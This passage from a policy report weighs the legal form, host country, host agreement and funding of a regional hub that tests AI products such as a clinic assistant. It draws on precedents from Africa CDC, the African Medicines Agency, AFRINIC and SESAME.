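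Africa CDC avoided that wait by starting as an organ of the African Union (AU). Under the *Statute of the African Centres for Disease Control and Prevention* (2016), the agency came into being when the AU's Assembly of heads of state adopted the text, and no national ratification was needed. It takes its legal personality from the AU and can sign agreements and own property within AU rules, which also govern most of its recruitment. Its staff have diplomatic immunities, and host agreements cover the agency's status in each country.

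The Statute gives the agency little power over governments. The agency can support and advise them, help them align their policies and, in a cross-border emergency, send responders in consultation with the affected states. An AI hub with the same powers could give Uganda's ministry a damning report on the clinic assistant, but the ministry could still buy the product.

A regional economic community can put more legal force behind a hub. The East African Community's council of ministers can issue regulations that bind member states, so it could require them to accept the hub's reports, which the hub itself could not do. A Middle Eastern hub needs a different parent organisation. If an Arabic-language hub had members from Morocco to Oman, neither the AU nor the Gulf Cooperation Council would cover them all. Its founders would have to write a separate treaty or place it under the Arab League,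 to which both countries belong.

A non-profit company is quicker to set up because it needs only registration in one country. SADCAS, which accredits laboratories for several southern African states, takes this form. Contracts and the host country's data protection law protect the company's data, but a local court can order it to hand over files. Its foreign staff need ordinary work permits. It can't bind any government, though governments can sit on its board and promise separately to use its results.

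A university programme is even quicker to set up, since the university already has a payroll, an ethics committee and experience of bringing in foreign academics. The university signs the contracts and is responsible for any breach. It can hold confidential data, but academics expect to publish, and a supplier will want to know exactly what a doctoral student may put in a thesis. Like a company, a university can't bind governments.

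A national agency that works for neighbours under service contracts has the clearest authority over data at home, often backed by official secrecy laws. Neighbouring governments may worry that the agency's government can read their files. Civil service rules may stop the agency from hiring foreigners for permanent posts, though secondments can help. A contract can oblige a client such as Uganda to pay for a test and keep the supplier's secrets, but it won't normally oblige the client to accept the result.

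| Legal form | Can it hold confidential data? | Can it employ foreign staff? | Can it bind governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | Yes, usually with immunity from search | Yes, under its own rules | Yes, if they ratify and the treaty provides for it |
| Organ of the AU or a regional community | Yes, under the parent's rules and immunities | Yes, through the parent's recruitment system | Not by itself; the ministers of some communities can |
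| Non-profit company | Yes, under contracts and the host's law | Yes, with work permits | No |
| University programme | Yes, if its publication rules allow for secrecy | Yes, usually with little difficulty | No |
| National agency with service contracts | Yes, but its own government may have access | Often only on secondment or short contracts | At most its own government |

Organisations can also combine these forms. Africa CDC hired staff through the African Field Epidemiology Network, a non-profit body with a faster recruitment system, according to *Africa CDC*, a brief for the American health policy organisation KFF (Michaud and Isbell, 2023). The United States' disease control agency paid for ten of the network's graduates to work at Africa CDC in its early years. An AI hub could likewise combine forms from the start, with a regional community as its legal parent and a company or university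 employing the evaluators.

### Africa CDC's regional collaborating centres

The closest precedent is Africa CDC's regional collaborating centres, which support the agency's work across groups of neighbouring states. Africa CDC lists five host countries: Egypt for Northern Africa, Gabon for Central, Kenya for Eastern, Nigeria for Western and Zambia for Southern Africa. The agency is a centre with branches, except that each branch serves a region rather than a single country.

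In 2015 the planners recommended that Africa CDC's governing board choose the regional centres, with input from its advisory council. Under the Statute, which heads of state adopted a year later, each region instead selects its own centre and the board approves the choice. Ten of the board's 15 members are health ministers, two from each region. Regional selection gave neighbouring states a reason to accept the host, because they had helped choose it, but it also gave regional politics more influence over a technical decision.

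The selection criteria cover expertise in public health, laboratory capacity, knowledge of the region's health hazards and a record of mobilising health workers. Candidates must also be able to represent the region and be willing to send extra staff to countries that run short, especially in an emergency. This last condition would suit an AI hub, because a host that lends evaluators to its neighbours only when its own ministries don't need them is in effect a national laboratory.

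The Statute is inconsistent about which institutions can be regional centres, a problem that founders of a hub should avoid. One article requires each centre to be a government-owned institution. The next also accepts an institution that gives substantial support to government health bodies. A private university with a strong laboratory could therefore qualify under the second article but not the first.

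For a later group of centres, which train and certify people in biosafety, Africa CDC invited institutions and member states to apply. Under the call, ASLM's *Expression of Interest Centres of Excellence* (2025), applicants needed documented support from the host government, suitable premises and relevant experience. Africa CDC planned to inspect the shortlisted sites before deciding. An open call at least lets outsiders see what candidates have to prove.

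Africa CDC's regional centres are hubs for disease surveillance and for emergency preparation and response, and they coordinate joint projects among their member states. Ministries of health and disease control agencies are the national contact points. The planners intended each centre to agree on its work with the ministries in its region, and its coordinator to write to Africa CDC's director if the work needed support from headquarters. Countries and regional economic communities can also ask Africa CDC directly for scientific or technical help.

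Much of the practical work is connecting existing laboratories. When Southern African countries met in Lusaka to start their centre, they planned to draw on universities, public health institutes, private laboratories and veterinary networks, according to PreventionWeb's *Southern Africa establishes the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention*. The Central, Western and Southern centres have since set up regional laboratory networks. The Center for Global Development, a research organisation, credits the Central African network with improving quality standards and helping prepare the region to respond to COVID-19. It also recommends a regional emergency operations centre under each of the five regional centres to coordinate emergency management.

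Setting up Africa CDC and its regional centres took much longer than the planners expected. They scheduled the launch for mid-2015, but it took place in January 2017. The agency was still negotiating with the designated host countries in 2017 and signed a hosting agreement for the East African centre in 2020, according to Africa CDC's *Strategic Plan 2023–2027*. Michaud and Isbell found that some of the regional centres became fully operational only in 2021.

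Host governments were still signing agreements after that. The Guardian Nigeria reported that Nigeria and Africa CDC signed theirs alongside a meeting of West African health ministers. Jean Kaseya, who became head of the agency in 2023, signed for it, so this was at least six years after the launch. In April 2026 Kenya signed a framework agreement to host the East African centre in Nairobi, which will serve 14 states, according to HapaKenya's *Kenya partners with Africa CDC to host the Eastern Africa health hub* (2026). It isn't clear how this relates to the 2020 agreement. Planners of an AI hub that relies on several host countries should expect some of them to take years to sign, and should design the hub so it can start work without them.

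The reviews concentrate on the agency's relationship with the AU. In its strategic plan, Africa CDC judged that it had performed well through three international health emergencies between 2017 and 2021, despite having too few people and too little money. It also concluded that the AU, as a political institution, was not set up to house an agency that must respond to emergencies. This is a self-assessment, but Michaud and Isbell, who interviewed experts, reached a similar conclusion. The AU often kept close control over hiring, travel and public communications, which slowed the agency down, and gave it little direct funding. Foreign donors paid for most of its work.

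In 2022 the AU made Africa CDC an autonomous agency. The World Health Organization's African office objected that the agency's new power to declare emergencies would overlap with the office's own role, according to Devex's *African Union passed statute giving Africa CDC more independence*. Formal autonomy also didn't settle who controlled the money. In Devex's *Africa CDC chief on health agency's past problems and promising future*, Kaseya said that donors' money had not been coming to the agency, which still had to account for it. The founding text of an AI hub with a large parent organisation should give the hub its own bank account, hiring procedure and right to publish.

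Less evidence exists about the five centres individually. The planners wanted the board to reconsider each centre's status no more than once every five years. The Statute instead required an evaluation at least once every five years, and allowed the board to replace a centre that performs badly. Africa CDC doesn't appear to have published any of these evaluations, so other organisations can't learn from them which hosts did well or why.

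### Where disease control is a poor guide

Infections cross borders, so each government has an interest in its neighbour's laboratories. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 persuaded heads of state to speed up the founding of Africa CDC. By contrast, an AI clinic assistant that misses emergencies in Uganda does no direct harm in Tanzania unless Tanzania has bought it too. Some AI dangers do cross borders, such as a security flaw in software that several countries use or a disinformation campaign in a shared language. But governments may feel less pressure to pay for a joint AI hub than for a joint disease agency, and founders may have to persuade them with lower costs rather than a common threat.

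An AI hub needs access to products that companies own, whereas a disease laboratory can examine a blood sample without a company's permission. A supplier can refuse access, limit the number of questions the hub asks, or replace the model a week after the test. Africa CDC's Statute offers no precedent for dealing with this. A hub therefore needs agreements with states and either contracts with suppliers or member governments that refuse to buy untested products.

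Health laboratories also started with more shared rules, because the International Health Regulations already placed duties on governments. One of Africa CDC's tasks was to help states meet those duties. AI testing has no equivalent, so a hub will often have to write a procedure before it can train people to follow it.

The regional health centres don't decide whether a company's product passes or fails either. An AI hub may have to tell a minister that a product from the host country is dangerous, and Africa CDC's experience gives little idea of how the host would react. Medicines regulators and accreditation bodies are better precedents here, because their decisions cost companies money.

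Africa CDC's model also depends on national public health institutes. By June 2023, only 19 of the AU's member states had established one and another 21 were working on one, with the largest gaps in Central and West Africa. AI testing has far fewer national bodies to build on, so the single institute that Segun and colleagues propose seems more realistic for the first few years than a network of equal centres, most of which don't exist yet.

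Distance, however, matters less to an evaluation hub than to an outbreak team, which has to travel to the outbreak. An evaluator in Nairobi can question the clinic assistant as easily as one in Kampala. The hub needs people in Uganda mainly to write and mark the Luganda cases and to watch nurses use the product. A contract with a dozen Ugandan clinicians and a desk in the health ministry might do most of a branch's work for a small fraction of the cost.

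## Choosing the host and writing the host agreement

The hub's evaluators can work from almost anywhere, but the organisation needs a home country where it can keep its bank account, sign contracts and employ people. That country's government decides who gets a work permit, and its courts can normally order the hub to pay a debt or hand over a file. The member states should therefore compare candidate countries carefully, then use a host agreement to set out the host's duties to the hub and the limits on its power over it.

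### What a host has to offer

Tests of products like the clinic assistant hardly need a data centre, though bidders will probably emphasise theirs. The hub needs steady electricity and a reliable internet connection. It needs much more computing power if it runs large models itself, for instance to test a freely downloadable model on which several suppliers in the region have built products. The members should estimate the first three years' work before they give a large data centre much credit. They should also ask whether the government has ever cut off the internet during an election or a protest, since another shutdown would stop most of the hub's testing.

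Specialists are harder to bring in than servers. The hub will want AI engineers, security testers, clinicians and linguists. If the host has only a dozen people who can test AI systems, a hub that hires six of them will weaken the host's regulator.

Staff from neighbouring countries must also be able to enter the host country and work there. Each country bidding to host could report how long it took last year to issue work permits to citizens of each member state. The slowest figure matters more than the average, because if Sudanese or Congolese evaluators, for example, can't get in, the hub will gradually fill up with the host's own citizens.

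The host country needs a data protection law that protects patient records and lets them in and out of the country. If it has no data protection law, a neighbouring country's ministry has little assurance about what happens to its records. If the law forbids health records from leaving the country, the hub can't send Ugandan cases to a second panel of clinicians in Tanzania.

The members also need a host whose courts are independent, predictable and reasonably quick, because even a hub with legal immunities may have disputes with its landlord or suppliers. Political stability includes stable relations with the other members. A host that closes its border with one of them every few years is a poor choice, even if it is calm at home.

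The remaining criterion is the host government's independence from the companies that build AI models. The hub can rent computing power abroad and recruit specialists from other countries if the host country lacks them, but it has no similar way to make up for a host government that is too close to the developers the hub tests.

### Hosts that build their own models

Several Gulf governments own or invest in AI developers, as Alexander (2026) describes in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute. In Abu Dhabi, a brother of the ruler formed G42, which has built large language models. G42 and a state investment fund then set up the investment company MGX, which co-founded Stargate, the data-centre project of the American company OpenAI. The Emirati state therefore has an interest in a foreign developer as well as a domestic one.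 Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, which took over the Arabic model ALLaM from the state's data and AI authority. Qatar has its own Arabic model, Fanar, and its sovereign fund launched an AI infrastructure company, Qai, in December 2025.

This problem could easily arise with the clinic assistant if its supplier builds it on G42's Swahili model, a rival builds a similar product on an American model, and a hub in Abu Dhabi tests both. In 2024 G42 and Microsoft announced a data centre in Kenya that was to use the Swahili model, although the project appears to be on hold.

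The host government would gain if the G42 product did well, and it could help without falsifying anything. It could press the hub to set the passing score just below the G42 product's score, or to hold back an unfavorable report until a ministry had made its purchase. The hub would also learn the rival's weaknesses in confidence, and an employee who moved to G42 could take that knowledge along. G42's engineers might obtain the test cases and train their model on them.

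Suspicion alone can do much of the same damage. If the hub tests both products fairly and G42's wins, the rival can still claim that the host arranged the result, and a ministry that preferred the rival has an excuse to ignore the report. Staff might also mark the host's products too harshly to prove their independence. Gulf neighbours have particular reason to be wary. Alexander finds no coordinated approach to AI among the six Gulf states and thinks they may be competing.

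Some people count the host's investments as a strength. This makes sense for a national institute, since a state wants to know about faults in what it has paid for. The institute that MBRSG proposed for the UAE, for example, would help to protect $1 trillion of Emirati investment in new technology. But neighbours who relied on its results would want to know what it would do if publishing a fault reduced the value of that investment. The Cyber Security Council's test lab raises a similar concern, because it already relies on the tools of a partner that sells AI software.

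The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh shows how these roles can overlap. The Saudi cabinet approved it on 25 July 2023, with legal personality and financial and administrative independence, according to AAP's *Announcement of ICAIRE's Classification as a UNESCO Category 2 Center*, a release from the organisers of a Saudi AI summit. UNESCO's member states then agreed to make it a Category 2 centre, which works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of it. UNESCO, the Saudi government and ICAIRE signed an agreement in September 2024. Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center* records that Abdullah Al-Ghamdi signed for the government as president of the data and AI authority and also chaired ICAIRE's board. That authority had developed ALLaM before HUMAIN took it over.

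In 2026 the Saudi cabinet approved ICAIRE's 23-article statute, which confirms the centre's independence, allows it to open branches abroad and extends its activities to all UNESCO member states, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center*. ICAIRE does research, training and policy advice, so the overlap may do little harm there, but it would be a serious problem for a hub that tested ALLaM under the same chairman. Financial and administrative independence lets a centre run its own budget and staff, but neighbours also need to know who appoints the board. UNESCO's involvement gives ICAIRE international standing, but the cabinet could presumably amend the statute. The members of a regional hub should put its independence into a text that the host can't change alone.

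It would be too strict to exclude every country with an AI industry, because those countries have many of the specialists. The British institute tests models from companies based in Britain, and other governments still read its work. The members could instead grade each bidder's independence on a scale like this one:

| Rating out of 10 | The host government's position |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | It has no money in any AI developer |
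| 7–8 | It gives grants to universities or start-ups but owns no shares and has no say in their products |
| 4–6 | It owns shares in a developer through a fund that has no authority over the hub |
| 1–3 | The agency that builds or funds models also appoints the hub's board |

If a country near the bottom of the scale still wins, the hub can reduce the problem by having a centre in another member state test any product linked to the host. It can also keep the test cases for those products abroad and publish a list of the host government's AI investments. These precautions take time and require another centre that can do the testing.

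### Scoring the bids

Suppose two countries bid. Host A has an excellent data centre, and its sovereign fund owns part of a model developer. Host B has modest facilities and gives a few research grants but owns no AI company. For simplicity, assume the assessors rate them on only three criteria.

| Criterion | Host A | Host B | Weights favouring facilities | Weights favouring independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
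| Facilities | 9 | 5 | 50% | 20% |
| Independence | 4 | 8 | 25% | 50% |
| Ease of entry | 6 | 7 | 25% | 30% |

With the weights that favour facilities, host A scores 9 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.25 = 7.0, and host B scores 6.25. With the weights that favour independence, host A scores 5.6 and host B scores 7.1, so the winner changes even though the ratings are the same.

The members should agree on the weights and publish them before bids open, because setting them after seeing the bids would in effect let members choose the winner. For example, host A might lead by four points on facilities, while host B leads by four on independence and one on ease of entry. When ease of entry counts for 25%, host A wins only if facilities count for more than about 41%. Any delegate could work this out in a few minutes and argue for 45% on apparently technical grounds.

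They should also agree on minimum ratings, because in an average a good data centre can make up for a lack of independence. If the minimum for independence is 5, host A is ruled out whatever the weights. The ratings are also uncertain. If inspectors rated host A's facilities at 7 instead of 9, its score under the weights favouring facilities would fall to 6.0, and host B would win under those weights too. Inspectors from countries that haven't bid should visit the sites, and the members should publish their ratings.

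### How the African Medicines Agency found its seat

The African Medicines Agency (AMA), a specialised agency of the AU, helps countries regulate medicines and align their rules. The AU invited offers to host it on 4 August 2021 and received thirteen expressions of interest, according to the Ethiopian News Agency's *Treaty for Establishment of African Medicines Agency Enters into Force*. Eight countries competed in the end, and Rwanda beat Algeria, Egypt, Morocco, Tanzania, Tunisia, Uganda and Zimbabwe, according to Africanews' *AU selects Rwanda to host HQ of new African Medicines Agency* (2022).

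The African Union's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQS) on the African Medicines Agency (AMA)* (2021) set out the procedure for choosing the agency's host. Assessment missions would review the bids, the states that had ratified the treaty would recommend a location, and the AU's Assembly of heads of state would decide. They were to apply hosting criteria that the AU had adopted in 2005, long before anyone could know who would bid. Setting criteria before the bidders are known is a good precedent for a hub, although criteria without agreed weights leave room for argument.

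In July 2022 the ministers on the AU's Executive Council chose Rwanda. The final vote was between Rwanda and Algeria, and a technical group had reportedly ranked Rwanda first, according to Research Professional News' *Algeria loses in African Union summit vote held in Zambian capital*. The technical ranking and the ministers' choice therefore seem to have agreed. A hub's founders should decide in advance what happens if the two differ, for example by letting ministers choose only among the two or three highest-scoring bidders.

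Countries could bid to host the agency before they had ratified its treaty. When the treaty came into force in November 2021, Egypt, Morocco, Tanzania and Uganda had not yet deposited a ratification with the AU, though all four later stood as candidates. Accepting such bids allows more candidates, but a hub could at least require the winner to ratify before signing the host agreement.

Shortly before the vote, the German company BioNTech began building a vaccine factory in Rwanda, according to Devex's *Rwanda chosen to host the African Medicines Agency*. If the AMA ever assesses a vaccine from that factory, it will be judging a product that matters to its host's economy. An AI evaluation hub would face a more serious version of this problem if its host government owned a model developer.

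The AU and Rwanda signed the host agreement on 10 June 2023, eleven months after the AU chose Rwanda, according to Rwanda's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The African Medicines Agency opened its headquarters in Kigali in November 2024 and got its first director-general in June 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*. Getting from the call for hosts to a director-general took nearly four years. Even with the seat chosen, only 31 of the AU's 55 members had ratified the treaty by February 2026, according to ENA's *AMA Urges All 55 AU Member States to Ratify Treaty* (2026).

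### AFRINIC's lawsuits in Mauritius

AFRINIC allocates internet addresses to network operators in Africa and the Indian Ocean region. It registered in Mauritius in 2004 as a non-profit company, and it now has about 2,500 members. The NRO, which coordinates the world's five regional address registries, said in a letter to two Mauritian ministers that African internet organisations chose Mauritius because they wanted a stable and consistent legal system. But because AFRINIC was an ordinary company, it had no immunity from the country's courts.

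Starting in 2013, AFRINIC issued about 6.3 million IP addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in Seychelles. When AFRINIC tried to take them back in 2021, the company got a court order blocking it, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. Cloud Innovation also claimed $1.8 billion in compensation, according to AFRINIC's *Court Cases*. The NRO says that the company filed more than 25 lawsuits in about a year, and that judges at least twice issued orders after hearing only its side. One order froze AFRINIC's bank accounts for nearly three months, and another stopped the annual election of directors.

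AFRINIC then had no board or chief executive from June 2022 to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Heads of department ran it under a series of receivers appointed by the Supreme Court. In June 2025 the receiver annulled a board election after allegations that people had voted with fraudulent powers of attorney. Members elected a board that September, after the court ordered the country's Electoral Commissioner to supervise the vote. The receiver was still in place in November 2026, when he and Cloud Innovation were disputing whether the company belonged on the register of members (Nkosi, 2026, *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). Cloud Innovation has also asked the court to wind AFRINIC up. CircleID's commentator expects the court to take up this petition in February 2027, though he relies partly on unnamed sources.

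Much of this history comes from AFRINIC and its allies. Cloud Innovation argues that court-supervised liquidation is the only way to protect the networks that depend on the registry. Whoever is right, one determined opponent has used ordinary company law to keep a continental organisation in court for more than five years. The supplier of a clinic assistant that failed a hub's test might try the same, starting by asking a court to stop the hub from publishing the results.

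AFRINIC kept working, and its critical services were typically available more than 99.7% of the time in 2025. At the end of that year it held $20.4 million in cash, about four times its annual operating costs. A new hub won't have such reserves, so if a court froze its account for three months, it would probably lose its evaluators.

AFRINIC had repeatedly asked Mauritius to recognise it as an international organisation. The NRO supported the request and argued that AFRINIC would still be accountable under Mauritian law. In July 2025 the prime minister used a special power under the Companies Act to designate AFRINIC a "Declared Company", and the president appointed a judge to investigate it. MyBroadband reported that the prime minister was by then speaking of serious damage to Mauritius's reputation as a jurisdiction. A host country therefore also has reasons to settle a hub's legal status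 at the start.

### What the 2026 war showed about the Gulf

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iranian strikes hit all six Gulf Cooperation Council states within hours. Alexander reports that on the second day of the war an Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre in Dubai. The strike damaged the structure and started fires, and the fire-suppression system flooded the building. Nearby strikes disrupted another Amazon site in Dubai and one in Bahrain. Iran called the sites legitimate targets because the American military runs AI systems on Amazon's cloud.

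Amazon divides its cloud in the UAE into three separate zones so that customers can carry on when one fails. The strikes impaired two of the three, and banks and payment services across the region suffered outages. Amazon then advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. A hub that kept its test cases in one zone and a copy in another, normally a sensible precaution, could have lost access to both. That hub would have had no military role, but it would have shared a cloud provider with the American military.

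The war affected workers as well as buildings. Recruiters reported a sharp fall in job advertisements and applications, and Alexander mentions many anecdotal reports of migrants leaving or considering it. A hub in the Gulf would rely heavily on foreign evaluators, so even if its computers had kept running, it might have had too few people to mark the replies.

None of this rules out the whole region. Saudi Arabia and Oman suffered fewer attacks than the other Gulf states and lie farther from Iran, and Alexander suggests that the Saudi Red Sea coast may now attract more data centres. However, in February 2024 a ship hit by Houthi forces dragged its anchor across three internet cables in the Red Sea. Alexander still expects the Gulf to remain prominent in AI, but he wrote during the war and thought investors' confidence would depend on how it ended.

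An evaluation hub is also much easier to protect than a company that trains models, because its test cases and results fit on a few disks. It could be based in Muscat or Riyadh, keep encrypted copies in Nairobi, and give staff the right to work from either city. G42 already markets "digital embassies", which store a foreign government's data in the Gulf while that government keeps legal authority over it. A Gulf hub could do the reverse, storing copies in an African member state while keeping legal authority over them.

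### The clauses of the host agreement

The members should negotiate the agreement with the leading bidders before they announce a winner, because a country that has already won has less reason to make concessions.

The clause on legal personality allows the hub to sign contracts, own property, open bank accounts and go to court in its own name. The host should recognise this status by law and promise not to change it without the members' consent. The clause should also allow the hub to keep money in other countries, so that one court order can't stop it paying salaries.

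The host agreement should give the hub immunity from lawsuits over its test reports, and protect its accounts from freezing orders and its files from search. Staff need immunity for what they do in their jobs, but not for private acts such as causing a car accident at the weekend. The hub should give up immunity in ordinary disputes over rent or unpaid bills, because otherwise local firms will hesitate to deal with it. The director should be required to waive a staff member's immunity when its only effect would be to obstruct a criminal case.

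A deadline for issuing visas is more useful than a general promise of help. The host might agree to issue work permits within 15 working days to evaluators from any member state, their families and visiting clinicians, and to give written reasons for any refusal. The clause must still apply during a dispute between the host and a member, when members will need it.

The clause on premises should state who owns the building, who repairs it and who supplies backup electricity. It should also prevent the host from moving the hub without the hub's consent. The budget should list any rent or running costs that the host covers, with dates and amounts.

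The host agreement should be most detailed on custody of data and test sets. A ministry that sends patient records should still own them and be able to recall them. The hub should keep a second copy of its files in another member state, hold the encryption keys outside the host country, and log everyone who opens a test set. The host's ministries and companies should get no access that other members don't have. The agreement should also name an independent officer patients can complain to.

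The host will want some right to inspect the hub. It has good reasons to check fire safety and working conditions, and it may worry about what foreign staff are doing with the hub's collection of security flaws. Inspectors could enter with a few days' notice and an escort from the hub, or at once in a fire or similar emergency. They should not open files or copy disks. If the host suspects a crime, an inspector from another member state and one from the host could examine the relevant files together.

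Disputes need separate routes depending on who is complaining. The host and the hub could negotiate for 60 days and then go to arbitrators outside the host country. A supplier who thinks a report is wrong should be able to ask an independent panel for a review, a repeat test and, if necessary, a published correction. Without this, the hub's legal immunity would leave a company with a valid complaint no remedy, and its government would have reason to withdraw from the hub. Staff will also need a tribunal, which the hub could share with a larger organisation.

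The departure clause should cover both permanent and temporary moves. For a permanent move, a year's notice would give the hub time to find another host while the current host continued to issue visas and honour the immunities. The hub should be free to take its equipment and files, except anything the host has lent it. In a war or a coup, the director should be able to move staff and work abroad the same day, without asking permission or ending the agreement. Once a year the hub should run a complete test from its backup site, for instance by rescoring the clinic assistant's 500 cases, to check that the copies are complete and the staff can use them.

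## Paying for the hub

A hub that tests products such as the clinic assistant could probably run on about $3 million a year. Most of that would go to salaries, so funders who will still be contributing in the fifth year matter more than a large opening gift.

### What a modest hub costs

Suppose the hub employs 20 people and runs 12 tests a year, each in two languages. All the prices below are assumptions that founders should replace with local salaries and quotes.

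| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 people at an average of $80,000, including insurance and pensions | $1,600,000 |
| Native-speaker authors and raters | 24 language versions at $20,000 each | $480,000 |
| Computing and model access | A rented server with eight AI chips, plus $25,000 in fees to model companies | $200,000 |
| Security | Encrypted copies abroad, outside security testers and a locked test room | $200,000 |
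| Travel | 100 trips at $2,000 each | $200,000 |
| Premises, legal advice, audit and other costs | A lump sum | $320,000 |
| Total | | $3,000,000 |

Staff costs make up 53% of this budget, close to the 55% that Africa CDC's planners expected. Paying evaluators $120,000 each instead of $80,000 would add $800,000 to the total, while doubling the price of computing would add only $200,000.

The $20,000 for each language version covers 500 cases. An author spends half an hour writing each case, and three paediatricians spend ten minutes each agreeing on the answer. Two clinicians then spend ten minutes each marking the assistant's reply. That comes to about 667 hours of work at an assumed $30 an hour. Three-quarters of the money pays for writing the cases and agreeing on the answers, which the hub does once. When the supplier updates the assistant, the hub pays only for the marking, about $5,000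 per language.

An average test costs $250,000. A ministry planning to spend $100,000 on an assistant would not pay that alone, but it might pay a share if five neighbouring countries were considering the same product.

Computing is a small item in the hub's budget, although it dominates public discussion of AI in Africa. Capital FM reported that the continent has about 18% of the world's people and an estimated 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, while the United States has nearly 45%. The 2% figure from Segun and colleagues is Africa's share of the number of data centres, which suggests that African ones are small. This shortage is serious for companies that want to train models, but the hub's server would draw roughly 10 kilowatts. The Africa AI Council's strategy estimates that the continent needs 900 megawatts for AI by 2030, or 90,000 times as much.

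### Dividing the bill among members

If the member states pay the whole budget, they have to agree on shares. If six states split a $3 million budget equally, each pays $500,000, which may be too much for a small one. If they split it purely by GDP, a state with 2% of the group's GDP pays only $60,000, but a state with 50% pays half the budget and would probably expect to run the hub.

The members could instead share 40% of the budget equally and 60% by GDP. Each state then pays

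$3.0m × (0.4 ÷ 6 + 0.6 × its share of joint GDP).

Each state pays an equal $200,000. The largest state also pays half of the remaining $1.8 million, for a total of $1.1 million. The smallest also pays 2% of that remainder, for a total of $236,000.

| Share of joint GDP | Basic formula | With a 30% cap | If the largest state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,100,000 | $900,000 | – |
| 20% | $560,000 | $640,000 | $960,000 |
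| 15% | $470,000 | $530,000 | $780,000 |
| 8% | $344,000 | $376,000 | $528,000 |
| 5% | $290,000 | $310,000 | $420,000 |
| 2% | $236,000 | $244,000 | $312,000 |

As a share of its economy, the smallest state pays more than five times as much as the largest. The best answer to its finance minister is that the state can send the hub as many requests as its bigger neighbours, and each test costs the same whoever asks for it.

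Under the basic formula, the largest state pays 37% of the budget. Germany, the largest contributor to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, pays about 20% under CERN's 2026 scale. A 30% cap would cut the largest state's payment by $200,000. If the others cover the difference in proportion to GDP, the second-largest state pays $80,000 more and the smallest $8,000 more. The other states would be subsidising a richer neighbour, but they would also lose less if it left.

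If it does leave, the other five have two main options. They can keep paying the same amounts, which gives the hub $1.9 million, enough for the 20 staff and $300,000 of other costs. Or they can keep the budget at $3 million and apply the formula again, as in the last column. The second-largest state's bill then rises by 71% to $960,000, or 32% of the budget. That is over the cap and may give it a reason to leave too.

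When CERN's governing council waived part of Ukraine's contribution for 2022 after Russia's invasion, it covered the gap by raising the other members' payments in proportion to their shares. The shortfall was 500,000 Swiss francs, about 0.04% of members' total payments at 2026 rates, so they could absorb it easily, but six states could not absorb a 37% loss in the same way.

The hub's founders should therefore require two years' notice of withdrawal, with payments continuing until the notice period ends. They should also hold a reserve of $900,000, enough to replace the largest capped contribution for one year. Saving that amount would take six years at 5% of the budget a year, so it makes sense to ask a founding donor to fill the reserve at the start. Donors who dislike paying salaries indefinitely may find a single payment easier to approve.

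### Arrears and blocked payments at SESAME

The formula sets what states owe, but they may fail to pay it. The best regional evidence on this comes from SESAME, a laboratory near Amman with a synchrotron, a ring that accelerates electrons to produce intense light for studying materials. Its members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. They pay the running costs through annual contributions, according to Nuclear Engineering International, while the capital came from Jordan, Israel, Turkey, the European Union and Italy.

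*Open Sesame* (Bardsley) reported that SESAME's annual fees ran up to $600,000, depending partly on GDP, and that in 2017 the laboratory was receiving only about half of what members owed. In 2016, only Jordan and Turkey had paid their annual and capital contributions in full, according to Scientific American's *First Middle Eastern X-Ray Factory Readies for Action*. Cyprus had paid nothing towards running costs since its financial crisis in 2011, and Pakistan had paid half of its 2016 dues. SESAME dropped Bahrain for not contributing. SESAME's scientific director, Giorgio Paolucci, told The World (2018) that money was a bigger challenge than the region's politics.

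If the AI hub collected half of its contributions, it would have $1.5 million and could not cover its salaries. SESAME may be an extreme case, since most of its members have small science budgets and difficult relations with one another. But members also fall behind on contributions in less strained groups, such as the European Cooperative Programme for Plant Genetic Resources (ECPGR), which has a five-year budget of €3.1 million. ECPGR's *2025 Financial Report* shows that five countries owed €191,500 at the end of 2025, about 15% of the contributions due by then. Many African governments also have tight budgets. Public debt across the continent averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, according to African Development Bank figures in News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026).

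Sanctions can stop a willing member from paying its share. In March 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each agreed to give $5 million towards building SESAME, according to EPS News' *SESAME receives funding agreement for 2012-2016* (2012). Sanctions then stopped Iran from transferring money abroad, and it could not pay until January 2016. An AI hub with a member under sanctions could have the same problem.

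According to Iran Times, a state loses its vote in the United Nations General Assembly when its arrears reach its contributions for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly decides that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control. A hub could adopt the same rule and require a member that sanctions prevent from paying to show that it had set the money aside, perhaps in an account at its own central bank. The member could also pay its own clinicians to write and mark test cases, if the sanctions allow it.

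In 2011, SESAME was about $35 million short of what it needed to finish construction. According to Lucibella, Israel offered $1 million a year for five years if four other members also contributed, and Jordan and Iran joined it. Physics Today's *Open SESAME?* (2011) described the condition as a matching pledge from one more member. Such conditions are useful because they reassure finance ministries that they won't be paying alone, but one government's delay can hold up everyone's money.

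Outside funders covered much of the remaining gap. The EU first gave €5 million for SESAME's construction, EUbusiness reported, and by 2015 it had contributed $11 million, according to Llewellyn-Smith, then president of SESAME's council. European laboratories donated used equipment. Even so, SESAME opened in 2017 with two beamlines, the stations where scientists use the light, instead of the planned four. Its director thought it could have started in 2011 or 2012 with enough money.

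The new equipment also added running costs. In 2017 electricity cost $100,000 a month, and the managers expected that to double at full operation. EU grants to the Jordanian government later paid for a solar plant about 30 kilometres away, whose output the grid credits to SESAME, according to *Environmental sustainability in basic research* (2023). Similarly, a donated server raises an AI hub's running costs because it needs power, repairs and an engineer, while a grant for writing 500 Luganda test cases lowers them because the hub can reuse the cases for several years.

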